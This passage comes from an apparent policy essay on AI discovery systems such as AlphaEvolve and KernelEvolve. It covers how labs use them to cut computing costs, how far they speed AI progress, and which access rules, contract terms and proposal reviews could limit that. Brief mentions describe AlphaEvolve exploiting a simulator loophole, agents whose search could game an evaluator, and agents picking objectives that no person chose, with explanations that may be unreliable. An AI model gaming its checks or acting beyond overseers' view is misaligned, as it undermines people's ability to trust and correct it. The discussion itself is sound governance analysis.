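Suppose operators in the invented example also submit 500 problems for other reasons. If one answer in 100 later saves 0.1% of training costs, these problems save another 0.5%, as much as the AI-directed problems that reviewers missed. A stricter review would not help, because the reviewers had no reason to stop these submissions.

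The best reply is that a general result usually needs further work before it speeds up AI, and that this work is often an AI-directed problem itself. For example, AlphaTensor's method with 47 multiplications works in arithmetic modulo 2, which people do not normally use to train neural networks. AlphaTensor's speed gains on two AI chips came from separate searches, where it found methods that used more additions than the older method but in a form that the compiler could combine efficiently. Methods it tuned for one chip did not do as well on the other.

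If an operator has to return to the system to tune a general result for a chip, the owner gets a second chance to refuse. This second submission includes a timing program for an AI chip, so the owner can recognize its likely use much more easily.

This reply is weaker for answers that transfer easily. The methods AlphaTensor tuned for matrices of one size also saved time on larger ones, without any new search. Once a general result is public, engineers can also adapt it by hand or with other software. Unforeseen uses limit what any review can achieve, probably more so for work on algorithms and chips than for work on cap sets. A domain restriction could reduce unforeseen uses further, but only by excluding the underlying mathematics or engineering for everybody, with the drawbacks described earlier.

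### AI agents that choose the problems

The operator may itself be an AI agent. Google provides six sets of ready-made instructions, called skills, for coding assistants, and these cover more than running the search. One helps an assistant judge whether a problem suits AlphaEvolve and advises on how to build the evaluator, and another covers the design of experiments.

AI systems had already taken over some of this work in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*. A mathematician typed a short description of a problem, and an assistant drafted the full problem statement, the seed program and the evaluator. A second AI agent then checked the draft for loopholes that the search might exploit. One participant "deliberately didn't spend too long" deciding what to ask for, expecting it to be easier to correct the assistant's guess. Another said that without this help they "would have never really gotten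 anywhere". However, in internal tests, both the users' descriptions and the assistant's drafts sometimes needed correction.

In all these cases, a person still picks the topic, and the AI system turns it into something AlphaEvolve can optimize. But a company could go a small step further and tell an agent to reduce its computing bill. The agent could look for slow code, decide that a training kernel is a promising target, write the evaluator and submit the problem. No person would have chosen the kernel, and perhaps nobody at the company would know about the choice until the agent reported a saving.

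Letting AI agents choose the problems seems to undermine the whole argument, because the outcome then depends once more on what AI systems are able and inclined to do. Restricting the discovery system would not help much either, since the agent directing it can be as general as its developers can make it. The discovery system would only be a tool that the agent uses when a problem has the right form.

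However, the definition of S does not require a human operator. An owner can refuse an AI-directed problem from an agent just as it can refuse one from an engineer. The agent also needs somebody's account. Google Cloud instructs users to log in before asking the assistant for anything, so the owner can hold a person or an organization responsible for what the agent submits. For limiting a system's contribution, it may not matter much whether the idea came from the account holder or the agent.

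The volume of problems does matter. The 11 mathematicians had AI assistance, but they still had to think of problems, look at results and decide what to try next. Some lost track of their own work, and one complained that "telling my experiments apart is really difficult". Agents could remove this bottleneck. If they submitted ten times as many AI-directed problems in the invented example, the same 90% review would let through 50 instead of five. The saving would return to about 5% if the additional problems were as valuable as the original ones, though they might not be, because people tend to pursue the best opportunities first. Even so, a review designed for the number of problems that people can think of may be far too weak for agents, and a cap on each account's runs could then matter more than the review's accuracy.

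Agents would also make it harder to find out what an answer will be used for. An engineer who submits a kernel usually knows which program will use it, but an account holder who has asked an agent to lower costs may not, and the agent's own explanation may be unreliable.

The published skills have limits that slow this down a little. They work only with Python code, although AlphaEvolve itself accepts any language, and Google has tested them on only one section of code at a time. The product is still early, and Google has strong commercial reasons to remove these limits.

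### Operators who go elsewhere

A refusal reduces what one system contributes, but the operator may solve the same problem with a different one. Georgiev and colleagues name several open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

Suppose that other systems answer half of the refused problems in the invented example equally well. The review refuses 45 problems, but 22.5 of them are still solved. Together with the five that the review missed, they save 2.75% of training costs instead of 0.5%. The review still prevents almost half of the original saving, but its effect on AI progress is much smaller than the owner would conclude from its records.

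A domain restriction has the same weakness. It removes 20 problems, but other systems solve ten of them, and the saving is 4% instead of 3%. The existence of other systems is therefore a reason to expect less from any measure a single owner takes, but not to prefer domain restrictions to control over submissions.

The objection is also weaker when the system's owner is the main source of AI-directed problems. A large AI laboratory has its own chips, its own training software and an enormous computing bill, so it has more to gain from a faster kernel than almost any customer. If the laboratory agreed not to submit such problems to its own discovery system, it could easily install an open-source search program instead. The agreement's effect would then depend on whether it also covered that program and the general-purpose coding agents that the laboratory's engineers already use.

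## How laboratories use discovery systems to cut their own computing costs

Some of the first problems Google gave AlphaEvolve came from the company's own data centers, chips and training software. The AlphaEvolve white paper describes four of these projects, and later publications describe several more. The projects differ a good deal in how much they contribute to AI progress.

### What Google submitted

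One of the earliest projects concerned Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if half its processors are idle. Engineers call this idle capacity stranded. Novikov and colleagues treated each machine as a bin with limited processor time and memory, and each job as an item that takes up some of both. AlphaEvolve had to write a function that scores every suitable machine for a waiting job, so that Borg could favor the highest-scoring one.

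The seed program was the function that Google already used. The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centers. The function that won is short enough to check by hand. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory, then:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the function tends to give higher scores to machines where the job would take equal shares of the free processor capacity and free memory. A machine where the job needs 20% of each scores −2.4. A machine where it needs 10% of the free processor capacity and 40% of the free memory scores −4.75, and putting the job there would bring the machine closer to running out of memory while it still had unused processors.

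The new function also beat the old one on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and Google installed it everywhere. Measurements afterward showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The function considers only ordinary processors and memory, so this does not mean that Google gained 0.7% more AI chips. Novikov and colleagues do not say how much of the recovered capacity goes to AI.

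The tiling heuristic for training Gemini is much more clearly connected to AI progress. It made the kernel 23% faster on average than the heuristic that Google's experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time fell by about 19%. The kernel must then have accounted for roughly 5% of training time, which is the most that any improvement to it could have saved. To save much more, Google would need to improve many other parts of the training software.

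In another project, AlphaEvolve sped up attention, the calculation that a transformer (the design behind most language models) uses to relate the parts of its input to each other. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimized and that engineers do not normally change by hand. Each candidate was scored on its total running time and had to match the original code's output on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The attention code became 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. Google runs this transformer on graphics processors for inference, which means using a trained model to produce answers, so the direct benefit is to serving users. The speedup could also help training, because some training methods have a model produce many answers and learn from them.

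For the TPU, AlphaEvolve's task was to make an arithmetic circuit smaller and less power-hungry without changing what it computes. It found some unnecessary bits to remove, and the chip's designers checked the change and put it into an upcoming TPU. But Google's design software found the same waste at a later stage, so this discovery probably made little difference to the finished chip. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. They quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the silicon, but give no figure for the savings.

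The update also mentions work on caches, the small, fast memories that keep recently used data close to a processor. When a cache is full, a replacement policy decides what to discard. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) had AlphaEvolve design such policies and scored them in a public processor simulator by instructions completed per clock cycle. On recorded Google workloads, AlphaEvolve took two days to find a policy that beat the best previous one by 5.3%. Gupta and colleagues estimate that designing one by hand would take months. On an older, more heavily studied set of programs, AlphaEvolve took 18 days to find a 0.9% improvement, which they consider three to five times faster than people had managed.

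These results are less certain than the 0.7% that Google measured in its data centers, because they come from a simulator and AlphaEvolve once exploited a loophole in it. The language models also sometimes produced designs that exceeded the hardware's capacity, so the researchers checked the final designs by hand.

Two other results in the update concern general software. AlphaEvolve improved the way Spanner, Google's distributed database, merges its stored files. This reduced write amplification, the ratio of data physically written to data in the original write request, by 20%. AlphaEvolve also suggested compiler strategies that cut the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. The update does not describe the evaluator for either result.

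| Google's project | Objective | Evaluator | Reported result | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center scheduling | Strand less capacity | Simulator replaying past workloads | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Computing in general |
| Gemini tiling heuristic | Shorter running time | Timing on real TPUs | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | AI training |
| Attention kernel | Shorter running time | Timing, with outputs compared to the original | Kernel 32% faster | AI inference |
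| TPU circuit | Less area and power | Area and power, with checks that the function is unchanged | Change accepted for an upcoming chip | AI training and inference |
| Cache replacement | More instructions per cycle | Processor simulator | 5.3% better, in two days | Computing in general |
| Spanner storage | Less write amplification | Not described | 20% less | Computing in general |

Only the tiling heuristic has a published effect on AI training. Google has probably done more AI-directed work with the system than this suggests, since the May 2026 update also credits it with advancing "neural network building blocks" and generating synthetic data, but gives no figures for either. The update also lists safety measures for advanced AI models, an example of AI-directed work that has little to do with making AI cheaper or more capable.

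### Meta's kernel search

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a narrower discovery system. KernelEvolve writes kernels for AI chips and nothing else. An engineer names the operation, the chip and the performance goal, and a language model proposes candidates. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by the team that built it, defines the score of a candidate as:

score = running time of the standard version ÷ running time of the candidate

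A candidate that fails to run or gives wrong results scores zero. A score of 2 therefore means a correct kernel that takes half as long.

A later engineering post, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), reports that the system raised the number of requests one advertising model can handle by over 60% on Nvidia chips, and the training speed of another by over 25% on Meta's own chips. These gains are much larger than Google's 1%, but they are for individual models that choose which advertisements people see. They are weak evidence of how much the system could save in training a leading language model. The paper does report faster kernels for Llama, Meta's family of language models, including a version of attention that ran 4.6 times as fast as the baseline.

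KernelEvolve is evidence against the view that restricting a discovery system's domain is enough to limit its contribution to AI progress. Its domain is far smaller than AlphaEvolve's, but nearly every problem in it is AI-directed, because the chips and kernels exist to run AI models. In the notation used earlier, P is small but lies almost entirely inside A, so the restriction concentrates the system's work on AI.

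Meta also uses the records of past searches to train smaller models that specialize in writing kernels. These models need fewer attempts to find a good kernel, so each search helps reduce the computing needed for later ones. This feedback loop is fairly modest, because the trained models get better at writing kernels but not at AI research in general.

### General models doing the same work

OpenAI has reported similar savings without a restricted discovery system. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its models. Together with the model's other kernel work, this cut the total cost of serving by 20%, so OpenAI can serve 25% more on the same budget.

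GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several words ahead and the main model checks the guesses all at once. GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model, started the draft model's training, and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The resulting draft model made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Because GPT-5.6 Sol chose which experiments to run, its role went well beyond searching for a better version of one program.

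Some of this work also involves chip design. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, from November 2026, OpenAI reports that its models optimized circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom inference chip. Google has similarly used AI to optimize circuits in its TPUs.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made a similar claim about moving to new hardware. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that a model called Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, and that Claude wrote or adapted almost all the kernels. Similar moves had previously taken dozens of engineers months. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) gives a narrower version, in which the three days covered only one model and only prompt processing, the stage before a model starts to write its answer. A complete system would need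 more than this. Even so, access to another supplier's chips could be worth more to a laboratory than a small speedup on the chips it already has.

A rule that covered only AlphaEvolve and KernelEvolve would miss OpenAI's kernels entirely.

### Why owners choose these problems

Discovery systems are unusually well suited to cutting computing costs. For most research questions, someone must first invent a way to score solutions, as the mathematicians who spent months posing their problems found. A company that runs data centers already measures running time, memory, power and wasted capacity because it pays for them, and it has working code to use as a seed program.

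The tests are mostly automatic as well. A new kernel must give the same results as the old one, and a program can compare them. In two of Google's projects, the operators set up the problem so that almost nothing needed testing. The tiling heuristic could not change the arithmetic, and the Borg function could only rank machines that were already able to run the job. OpenAI has put more effort into testing, with software that checks the numerical correctness of the kernels its model writes.

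An owner also has data that few outsiders could supply. Google scored its scheduling function on records of its workloads, and the tiling heuristic on matrix shapes from users of its kernel. A university researcher could submit a scheduling problem, but the solution would fit a data center other than Google's.

*KernelEvolve* reports that Meta's advertising models make hundreds of trillions of predictions a day, so even marginal improvements in a kernel save millions of dollars. An expert takes two to eight weeks to write a kernel for one kind of chip, and a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months and can make that work obsolete. This recurring work makes automatic search attractive.

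A company that uses a discovery system to cut its own computing costs also keeps the savings. A tiling heuristic tuned to Google's kernels and chips cuts Google's costs whether or not Google publishes it, while a better circle packing is useful to anyone who reads about it and brings its discoverer mainly prestige.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a laboratory plans a training run costing $1 billion, and a search finds a kernel that cuts the cost by 1%. The laboratory saves $10 million. These figures are invented. The search itself also uses computing. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, and that spending around 100 hours of computing on scoring each candidate is feasible.

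If a search scores 5,000 candidates, each taking 100 hours at $2 per hour, scoring costs $1 million. The language models and the engineers' time add $200,000, so the whole search costs $1.2 million, or about an eighth of the saving. Timing a kernel should take much less than 100 hours. If it takes six minutes per candidate, scoring costs only $1,000, the whole search costs about $201,000, and the saving is about 50 times that.

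| Cost of the training run (invented) | Saving at 1% | Net gain, slow scoring | Net gain, fast scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $8.8 million | $9.8 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | −$0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| $10 million | $0.1 million | −$1.1 million | −$0.1 million |

The incentive depends heavily on how much the owner spends on computing. For the largest laboratory, the search would be worth running even if only one in five succeeded, because the expected saving of $2 million would still exceed the cost of the slow version. A company with a $10 million training run would lose money on either version unless it could use the kernel many times. This supports the earlier assumption that the biggest laboratories are the main source of AI-directed problems.

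The calculation treats the saving as money, which is correct for a laboratory that rents its chips by the hour. A company that owns its chips has already paid for most of them, so a faster kernel mainly frees up chip time, and somebody has to decide how to use it.

### Savings that may not speed up AI

These savings might not count as AI progress, because a laboratory could spend them on something else. OpenAI says its main aim in this work is to serve more text with the same hardware, while demand is growing faster than capacity. It says it will pass the improvements on to users as cheaper and more widely available AI. Its prices are consistent with this. One model in the GPT-5.6 family performs about as well on intelligence benchmarks as GPT-5.5 at half the price, although better training may explain more of that than better kernels.

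The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that OpenAI's engineers told colleagues they had more than halved the cost of inference. They applied the new techniques to people using ChatGPT without an account, and at one point needed only a couple of hundred graphics processors to serve all of them. The article does not report what happened to the processors this freed, or whether an AI system had found the techniques.

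Google's savings, too, could support several kinds of work. In the 2025 announcement, Novikov and colleagues write that the scheduling function lets Google complete more tasks with the same computing capacity. Those tasks could include searches, emails, videos and customers' programs as well as AI. Novikov and colleagues also mention that faster kernels could save energy.

These are good reasons not to add up the reported percentages and treat the total as a contribution to AI progress. But chips that serve users can often train models too, so a saving in one activity can free hardware for the other. A chip built only for inference, such as Jalapeño, is less flexible, but a company that spends less on serving users can still buy more hardware for training. Anthropic seems to think about efficiency partly in this way. In the passage that Willison quotes, it names its rate of discovering "compute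 multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same amount of computing, as one source of its computing advantage, but does not say how many of them its models discovered.

Owners of discovery systems disclose more about how they use the engineering time they save than about how they use the saved chip time. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize the Gemini kernel from several months to days (from weeks to days, according to the announcement). They expect kernel engineers to move on to higher-level optimization problems. Meta says that KernelEvolve lets engineers spend more time designing models and improving training techniques. By the companies' own accounts, the saved engineering time goes to AI development. It may matter more than the saved chip time.

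### What engineers would have found anyway

Another objection is that laboratories were looking for the same savings long before they had discovery systems. Google's engineers already tuned kernels by hand and with older search programs. If they would have found an equally good tiling heuristic six months later, AlphaEvolve contributed only six months of the saving. For a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on training (again an invented figure), that would be $5 million in total, instead of $10 million a year for as long as the kernel is used. The bits that AlphaEvolve removed from the TPU circuit are an extreme case, because other software found the same improvement during the same design process.

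Huang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *KERNELSHIFT*, tested how much AI agents can improve on code that experts have already optimized. They gave agents 99 kernels for processors based on designs by the British company Arm, and compared the results with the best existing code where it was available. The best agents' kernels ran 2.74 times as fast as those in one general-purpose library, but the best agent reached only 0.70 times the speed of kernels that Arm's own engineers had tuned by hand. Across 79 of the kernels, the agents tended to gain less where experts had already gained more (correlation −0.69).

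A very large speedup may mainly show that nobody had tried hard to optimize the existing code. In a popular program for running language models, the existing code for one simple operation was only 1.3 times as fast as a plain version, and agents typically beat it by a factor of six. The existing code for two harder operations was already 25 to 29 times as fast as a plain version, and the agents did not match it.

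This would suggest small gains for a leading laboratory, whose most important kernels have probably had the most attention, but I would not rely too much on this inference.

The tests used ordinary processors and allowed each agent only 40 tool calls. Google's 23% came from a kernel that its experts had already worked on. Newer models may also do better.

The objection is weakest for code that no expert would have had time to improve. Meta says that hand-tuning cannot keep up with its thousands of combinations of chip, model and operation. Many are too specialized to justify weeks of an engineer's work, but automatic search makes it worthwhile to improve them. Without it, those savings would probably not have happened for years, if at all.

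### Where the freed computing goes

Finding out whether a saving speeds up AI progress would require records of how a company uses its chips. The most useful records would divide chip-hours among training, research experiments, serving users and everything else, before and after each improvement. If Gemini's training takes 1% less time, Google could finish the same model slightly sooner, train it on slightly more data in the original time, or give the chips to another team. Comparing the chip-hours planned before the improvement with those actually used would help show which of these Google did.

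Company-wide totals would not be enough, because growth would hide the effect. If a company's computing capacity grows by 50% a year (again an invented figure), a 1% saving equals about nine days of growth, which nobody could see in an annual report. Prices are also weak evidence, since they depend on competition and the design of the model as well as the cost of running it.

Google, Meta and OpenAI publish the speedups and cost reductions they get from these systems, but not how they used the freed capacity. They may have commercial reasons for this, since competitors could learn from such figures how much computing each company devotes to training. Outsiders can therefore tell that a laboratory has saved computing on an AI-directed problem, but usually not how much of the saving went into the next model.

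### Who approves an internal objective

The same publications contain little about how a company decides which problems to give its own systems. *Magellan* (2026), on using AlphaEvolve to improve compilers, thanks six people by name for "providing optimization problems for LLVM and XLA". LLVM is a general compiler toolkit, and XLA compiles machine-learning programs. The acknowledgment suggests that individual experts proposed problems they knew about, but it does not mention anyone who could have rejected those problems.

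The fullest description is Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026), which covers an agent that uses KernelEvolve. The agent proposes experiments to improve advertising models and runs them for days or weeks. Before it starts, it estimates how much computing the plan will use, and an engineer has to confirm the approach. The agent may work only on the code for Meta's advertising models. Engineers go through a checklist before they give it access, and it pauses or stops when it reaches its budget.

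Meta's experience shows that a company can require approval for an agent's objectives without giving up much speed. Meta reports that three engineers using the agent proposed improvements for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model. But the approval it describes concerns cost and access. An engineer decides whether a plan is worth the chips it would use, and Meta does not mention reviewing whether the objective would speed up AI development more widely. There may be little need for such a review for models that rank advertisements. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol's work on its own kernels and draft model explains how engineers check the results, but not who approved the objectives.

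## Access policies for outside users

An access policy sets out who may submit problems to a discovery system and for which purposes. For AlphaEvolve's outside users, Google relies largely on its general contract terms for cloud AI services. The restrictions in those terms concern competition with Google, not the pace of AI progress.

### From private preview to general release

Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. Cloud customers first got access on 9 December, when Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, invited them to join a private preview. The only stated requirement was a problem that the customer could define in code and measure objectively. Customers with such a problem were to contact a Google Cloud representative, so Google could ask about their purpose before granting access, but the invitation mentions no purpose that Google would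 reject.

Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025) prohibits customers from using a preview product commercially or in production, or showing its output to a third party, without Google's written permission. The April 2026 version adds that customers may use previews only for evaluation and testing. Neither version names AlphaEvolve. If they applied to it, a customer needed Google's permission twice, once to run the system and again to use its results commercially or in production.

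This arrangement ended on 9 July 2026. Every Google Cloud customer can now use AlphaEvolve through the company's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026). New users start from the documentation and some example notebooks. Customers no longer have to describe their problem to Google before they start, though Google can still cut off a customer whose use it objects to.

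### AI-directed problems in Google's advertising

Google openly promotes AlphaEvolve for problems in AI development. The July announcement by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius begins with three examples of hard optimization problems, one of which is to "optimize a training architecture for a large AI model". It then describes how 16 organizations have used the system. At least five of their projects involved training or running machine-learning models.

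Klarna, a Swedish payments company and bank, used AlphaEvolve on the training pipeline of one of its biggest transformer models, which now processes training data twice as fast on the same hardware. The model's quality also improved. The search went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, and Klarna's engineers credit it with "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". The new code also had to give bit-for-bit identical results each time it ran, a requirement InfoQ attributes to financial regulation. Google Cloud's *Rex Lin*, a profile of the data scientist who led the project, describes Klarna's models as trained on billions of payment events.

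Doubling throughput halves the time needed for a fixed amount of training, whereas AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But Klarna presumably spends much less on training than Google. A company that halves its training costs would need to have been spending $20 million to save the $10 million in the earlier invented example. A doubling is also hard to interpret without knowing how well engineers had tuned the original code.

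Two of the other projects concern specialized models. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, used AlphaEvolve on models that predict the forces between atoms. Novikov and colleagues report that this made both training and inference roughly four times as fast. WPP, an advertising group, used AlphaEvolve to redesign models that predict campaign performance, and raised their accuracy by 5–10%. These problems are AI-directed by the definition used here, but a faster model of atomic forces does little to improve the next large language model.

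A company called Pebble used AlphaEvolve to work on an Nvidia tool that predicts how fast an AI model will run on a given set of chips and recommends a configuration. The tool multiplied its estimates by the same correction factor, 0.8, for every workload, which led to poor recommendations. AlphaEvolve found a formula that reduced the error by 56%. If Nvidia adopted the formula, every company that sets up its servers with the tool could benefit, including companies with far more chips than Pebble.

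Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, connected AlphaEvolve to its supercomputer Frontier. Gemini writes candidate kernels in Google's cloud, and Frontier compiles them, runs them on its AMD graphics processors and checks that the results are accurate enough. The kernels use mixed precision, doing some of the arithmetic with fewer digits to save time. The laboratory wants them for scientific software. It describes the work as a first step and does not report a speedup. AI companies also train models in mixed precision, and some of them use AMD chips, so a better way to move data on those chips might also help these companies.

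### What the contract prohibits

The relevant rules are in Google Cloud's Service Specific Terms, under the heading "Use Restrictions for AI/ML Services". They were in Section 16 of the 22 December 2025 version and had moved to Section 17 by July 2026, with almost the same wording.

Google's customers may not use an AI service or its output "to develop a similar or competing product or service". They also may not use the output to replace a Google model, directly or indirectly, or to "create or improve models similar to a Google Model". Google may suspend or terminate a customer's use immediately if it suspects a violation of either rule.

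These rules presumably cover AlphaEvolve, a Google Cloud AI service built on Gemini. The ban on competing products has an exception for the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which offers AlphaEvolve, but only for customers who do not use a closed model trained by Google. Gemini is such a model, so the exception does not seem to apply to AlphaEvolve.

The terms define a "Google Model" as one that Google trained and has not released openly, or a customer's modified version of one. This excludes Gemma, which Google has released openly, so a customer could use AlphaEvolve to build a replacement for Gemma, as long as the replacement was not also similar to Gemini. The terms do not define "similar". Google evidently does not object to Klarna's model, which is a transformer like Gemini but learns from payments instead of text.

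Suppose a bank and a start-up with its own chatbot submit the same kernel for training transformers. The bank may use the answer, but the start-up may not, because its chatbot competes with Gemini. The kernel's possible contribution to AI progress does not affect either outcome. If the bank then publishes the kernel, the rules do not clearly prevent the start-up from downloading it.

The rules can also exclude problems unrelated to AI. Google sells route planning, so a company that sells rival route-planning software might violate the terms by using AlphaEvolve to shorten its customers' delivery routes.

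Rivalry has some merit as a rough proxy for effect on AI progress. The companies that compete most directly with Gemini also have some of the largest training budgets, so a small saving is worth more to them than to almost anyone else. In the notation used earlier, excluding them removes from S the outside problems with the highest v(p). By excluding the AI developers it covers, the clause may limit AlphaEvolve's contribution more than a ban on all AI-directed problems from banks and retailers would.

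But the clause protects Google's commercial interests, so Google can waive it whenever selling to a rival is worth more than the protection. It does not cover companies that supply the whole industry without selling a competing model. It also binds only customers, not Google itself, which has the most to gain from AlphaEvolve.

Google has used a broader rule elsewhere. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) prohibited people from using the covered services "to develop machine learning models or related technology", whether or not they competed with Google. Applied literally to AlphaEvolve, this rule would have prohibited the work at Klarna, WPP and Schrödinger. It is much closer to a rule about AI progress, but too broad for a product that Google sells to data scientists.

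Google does not seem to have reconsidered the restrictions for AlphaEvolve. In Google Cloud's log of changes to its terms, which runs to 29 July 2026, the only update to this section after September 2024 is a new name and definition for customized models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have set similar limits on using their models to build competing products. OpenAI's business terms in 2025 prohibited customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products, except models that mainly classify or organize data and that the customer does not distribute. Anthropic's commercial terms that year prohibited customers from building a competing product, including by training competing models, without its approval. Under either company's terms, a bank could have used the models to speed up its own fraud detection.

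### Whether such terms can be enforced

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that US courts would enforce many of the restrictions in AI developers' terms of use. Copyright protects what people create, so it probably does not cover most of what a model generates, and perhaps not the model's weights either. A developer may then have no copyright to license. It could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law overrides some contract claims that would create something like copyright where none exists. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or a court order over a breach, although some had suspended accounts.

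Google's terms for its generative AI services treat output as the customer's data, and Google does not assert ownership of any new intellectual property in it. This gives Google little claim to the answers, so its remaining option is to suspend the customer's access, which it can do without going to court.

Suspending a user's access is a better deterrent for a chatbot than for a discovery system. Someone who uses a chatbot every day loses a lot when access ends, but if Google suspended Klarna, Klarna's training pipeline would still run twice as fast. A company that wants one very valuable kernel might accept the risk of losing its account afterward. The threat is stronger for a company that has to retune its kernels for each new generation of chips.

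If Google adopted a clause that barred outsiders from submitting problems aimed at AI progress but kept submitting its own, rivals could also reasonably argue that the clause was in effect a ban on competition. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable. In this case, a law would have the further advantage that it could apply to the system's owner as well as to outsiders.

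### Banned purposes, permitted purposes and proposal review

An owner that wanted its access policy to limit AI progress could add to its list of banned purposes any use of the system to make general-purpose AI models cheaper, faster or better to train or run. This would not affect most customers. Google already writes rules for particular research products, such as its preview terms for Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes research ideas, which prohibit uses that break laws on human subjects, animal welfare or biosafety. The weakness of a ban is that customers classify their own problems, so the owner has to find the ones who do so dishonestly.

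A list of permitted purposes reverses the default, so a customer whose purpose is missing has to ask for a change. How well the list limits use depends on how narrow its entries are. INAF's *Google AlphaEvolve*, a page from Italy's national astrophysics institute, lists fields that the system is "intended for", such as mathematics, life science, logistics and climate. The list describes AlphaEvolve's uses and does not restrict them, but if it were used as a restriction, its entry for "optimizing computer systems performance" would let an AI laboratory optimize nearly any kernel it wanted.

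The owner could also review each proposal before the work starts. Public supercomputers such as Frontier offer a precedent. Through its INCITE program, the US Department of Energy gives researchers from universities, companies and government laboratories large amounts of time on its most powerful machines. Applicants describe the problem, the method and the computing time they need. Outside experts judge the scientific merit, while staff at the computing centers check that the code can make good use of the machine. Proposals are due by about June for work that begins the following January.

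Google Cloud has promised access to AlphaEvolve and other scientific AI tools to researchers who win awards under the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's program for AI in science. The department picks the winners, so access under this offer depends on its judgment of the research rather than Google's.

Supercomputer reviewers decide whether a project deserves scarce computing time, but they don't consider whether its results might speed up AI. They could easily add that question, since they already know who is applying, what the code does and what it is for. But scientists accept a six-month wait because few other machines can do the work, whereas a logistics company with a routing problem would probably use a different provider.

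The number of experiments is also a problem. If each review took half an hour (an invented figure), the experiments that the 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* created would keep two reviewers busy full time. Reviewing whole projects would take far less time. Supercomputer centers do this when they approve a project and then let its members run many jobs. The owner would need a rule for when a project has changed enough to need a new review. A change in what the evaluator measures would be a sensible trigger, because it changes the objective.

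Customers may also not want to explain their plans to Google, which competes with many of them. An outside panel with a duty of confidentiality would help, but companies that closely guard their training methods might still prefer not to apply. Their absence would not undermine the aim of limiting the system's contribution to AI progress.

### The same four submissions under each design

An access policy might ban the purpose quoted above and permit logistics, scientific simulation and pure mathematics. Its reviewers might be able to see the seed program, the evaluator and how much computing the customer uses. They could then be asked to review a delivery company's routing problem, a bank's attempt to train its fraud model faster, a kernel for graphics processors, and a search in pure mathematics for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications.

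| Submission | Google's current rule | Banned purposes | Permitted purposes | Proposal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery routing | Allowed, unless the customer sells a rival product | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, after a wait |
| Bank's model training | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Probably allowed |
| GPU kernel | Depends on the customer | Depends on the stated use | Allowed for simulation only | Depends on which programs will use it |
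| Matrix multiplication | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |

A permitted list that omits financial models would exclude the bank's problem, giving up a result like Klarna's to avoid a very small effect on AI progress. The owner could add "financial models" to the list, but would have to keep making such additions as customers brought reasonable problems that nobody had thought of. A reviewer could instead approve the project, perhaps on condition that the bank does not publish any general method for training transformers.

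The kernel is the most important case, and the lists handle it badly. The same code can serve a molecular simulation or a language model, so under either list a customer only has to name the right purpose. A reviewer could ask which program will call the kernel. The reviewer could also look for evidence in the evaluator, which times candidate kernels on a chosen set of matrix shapes. Google's engineers took their shapes from users of a kernel for training Gemini, and an expert could probably tell such a set from the shapes that arise in chemistry. In the commercial service, however, the evaluator stays on the customer's machine, so reviewers would see it only if the policy required customers to hand it over.

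None of the designs is likely to block the matrix problem. A ban would not apply, because the mathematician does not have the banned purpose, and a permitted list that excluded pure mathematics would be hard to defend. A reviewer might suspect that the answer will help AI one day but could not say how much. If somebody later asked to tune the method for an AI chip, the owner could refuse then, since that would be a kernel problem.

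I think the best policy for outside users would combine a ban with selective review. Routing problems and pure mathematics would not need approval. Code for AI chips and for training neural networks would need it, but only from customers who use a lot of computing or plan to publish the result. The encryption kernels for Google's TPUs would be reviewed rather than refused, and a small company could train a fraud model without review. The thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, and a large company could try to avoid review by submitting through a small one.

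### What open-source search programs change

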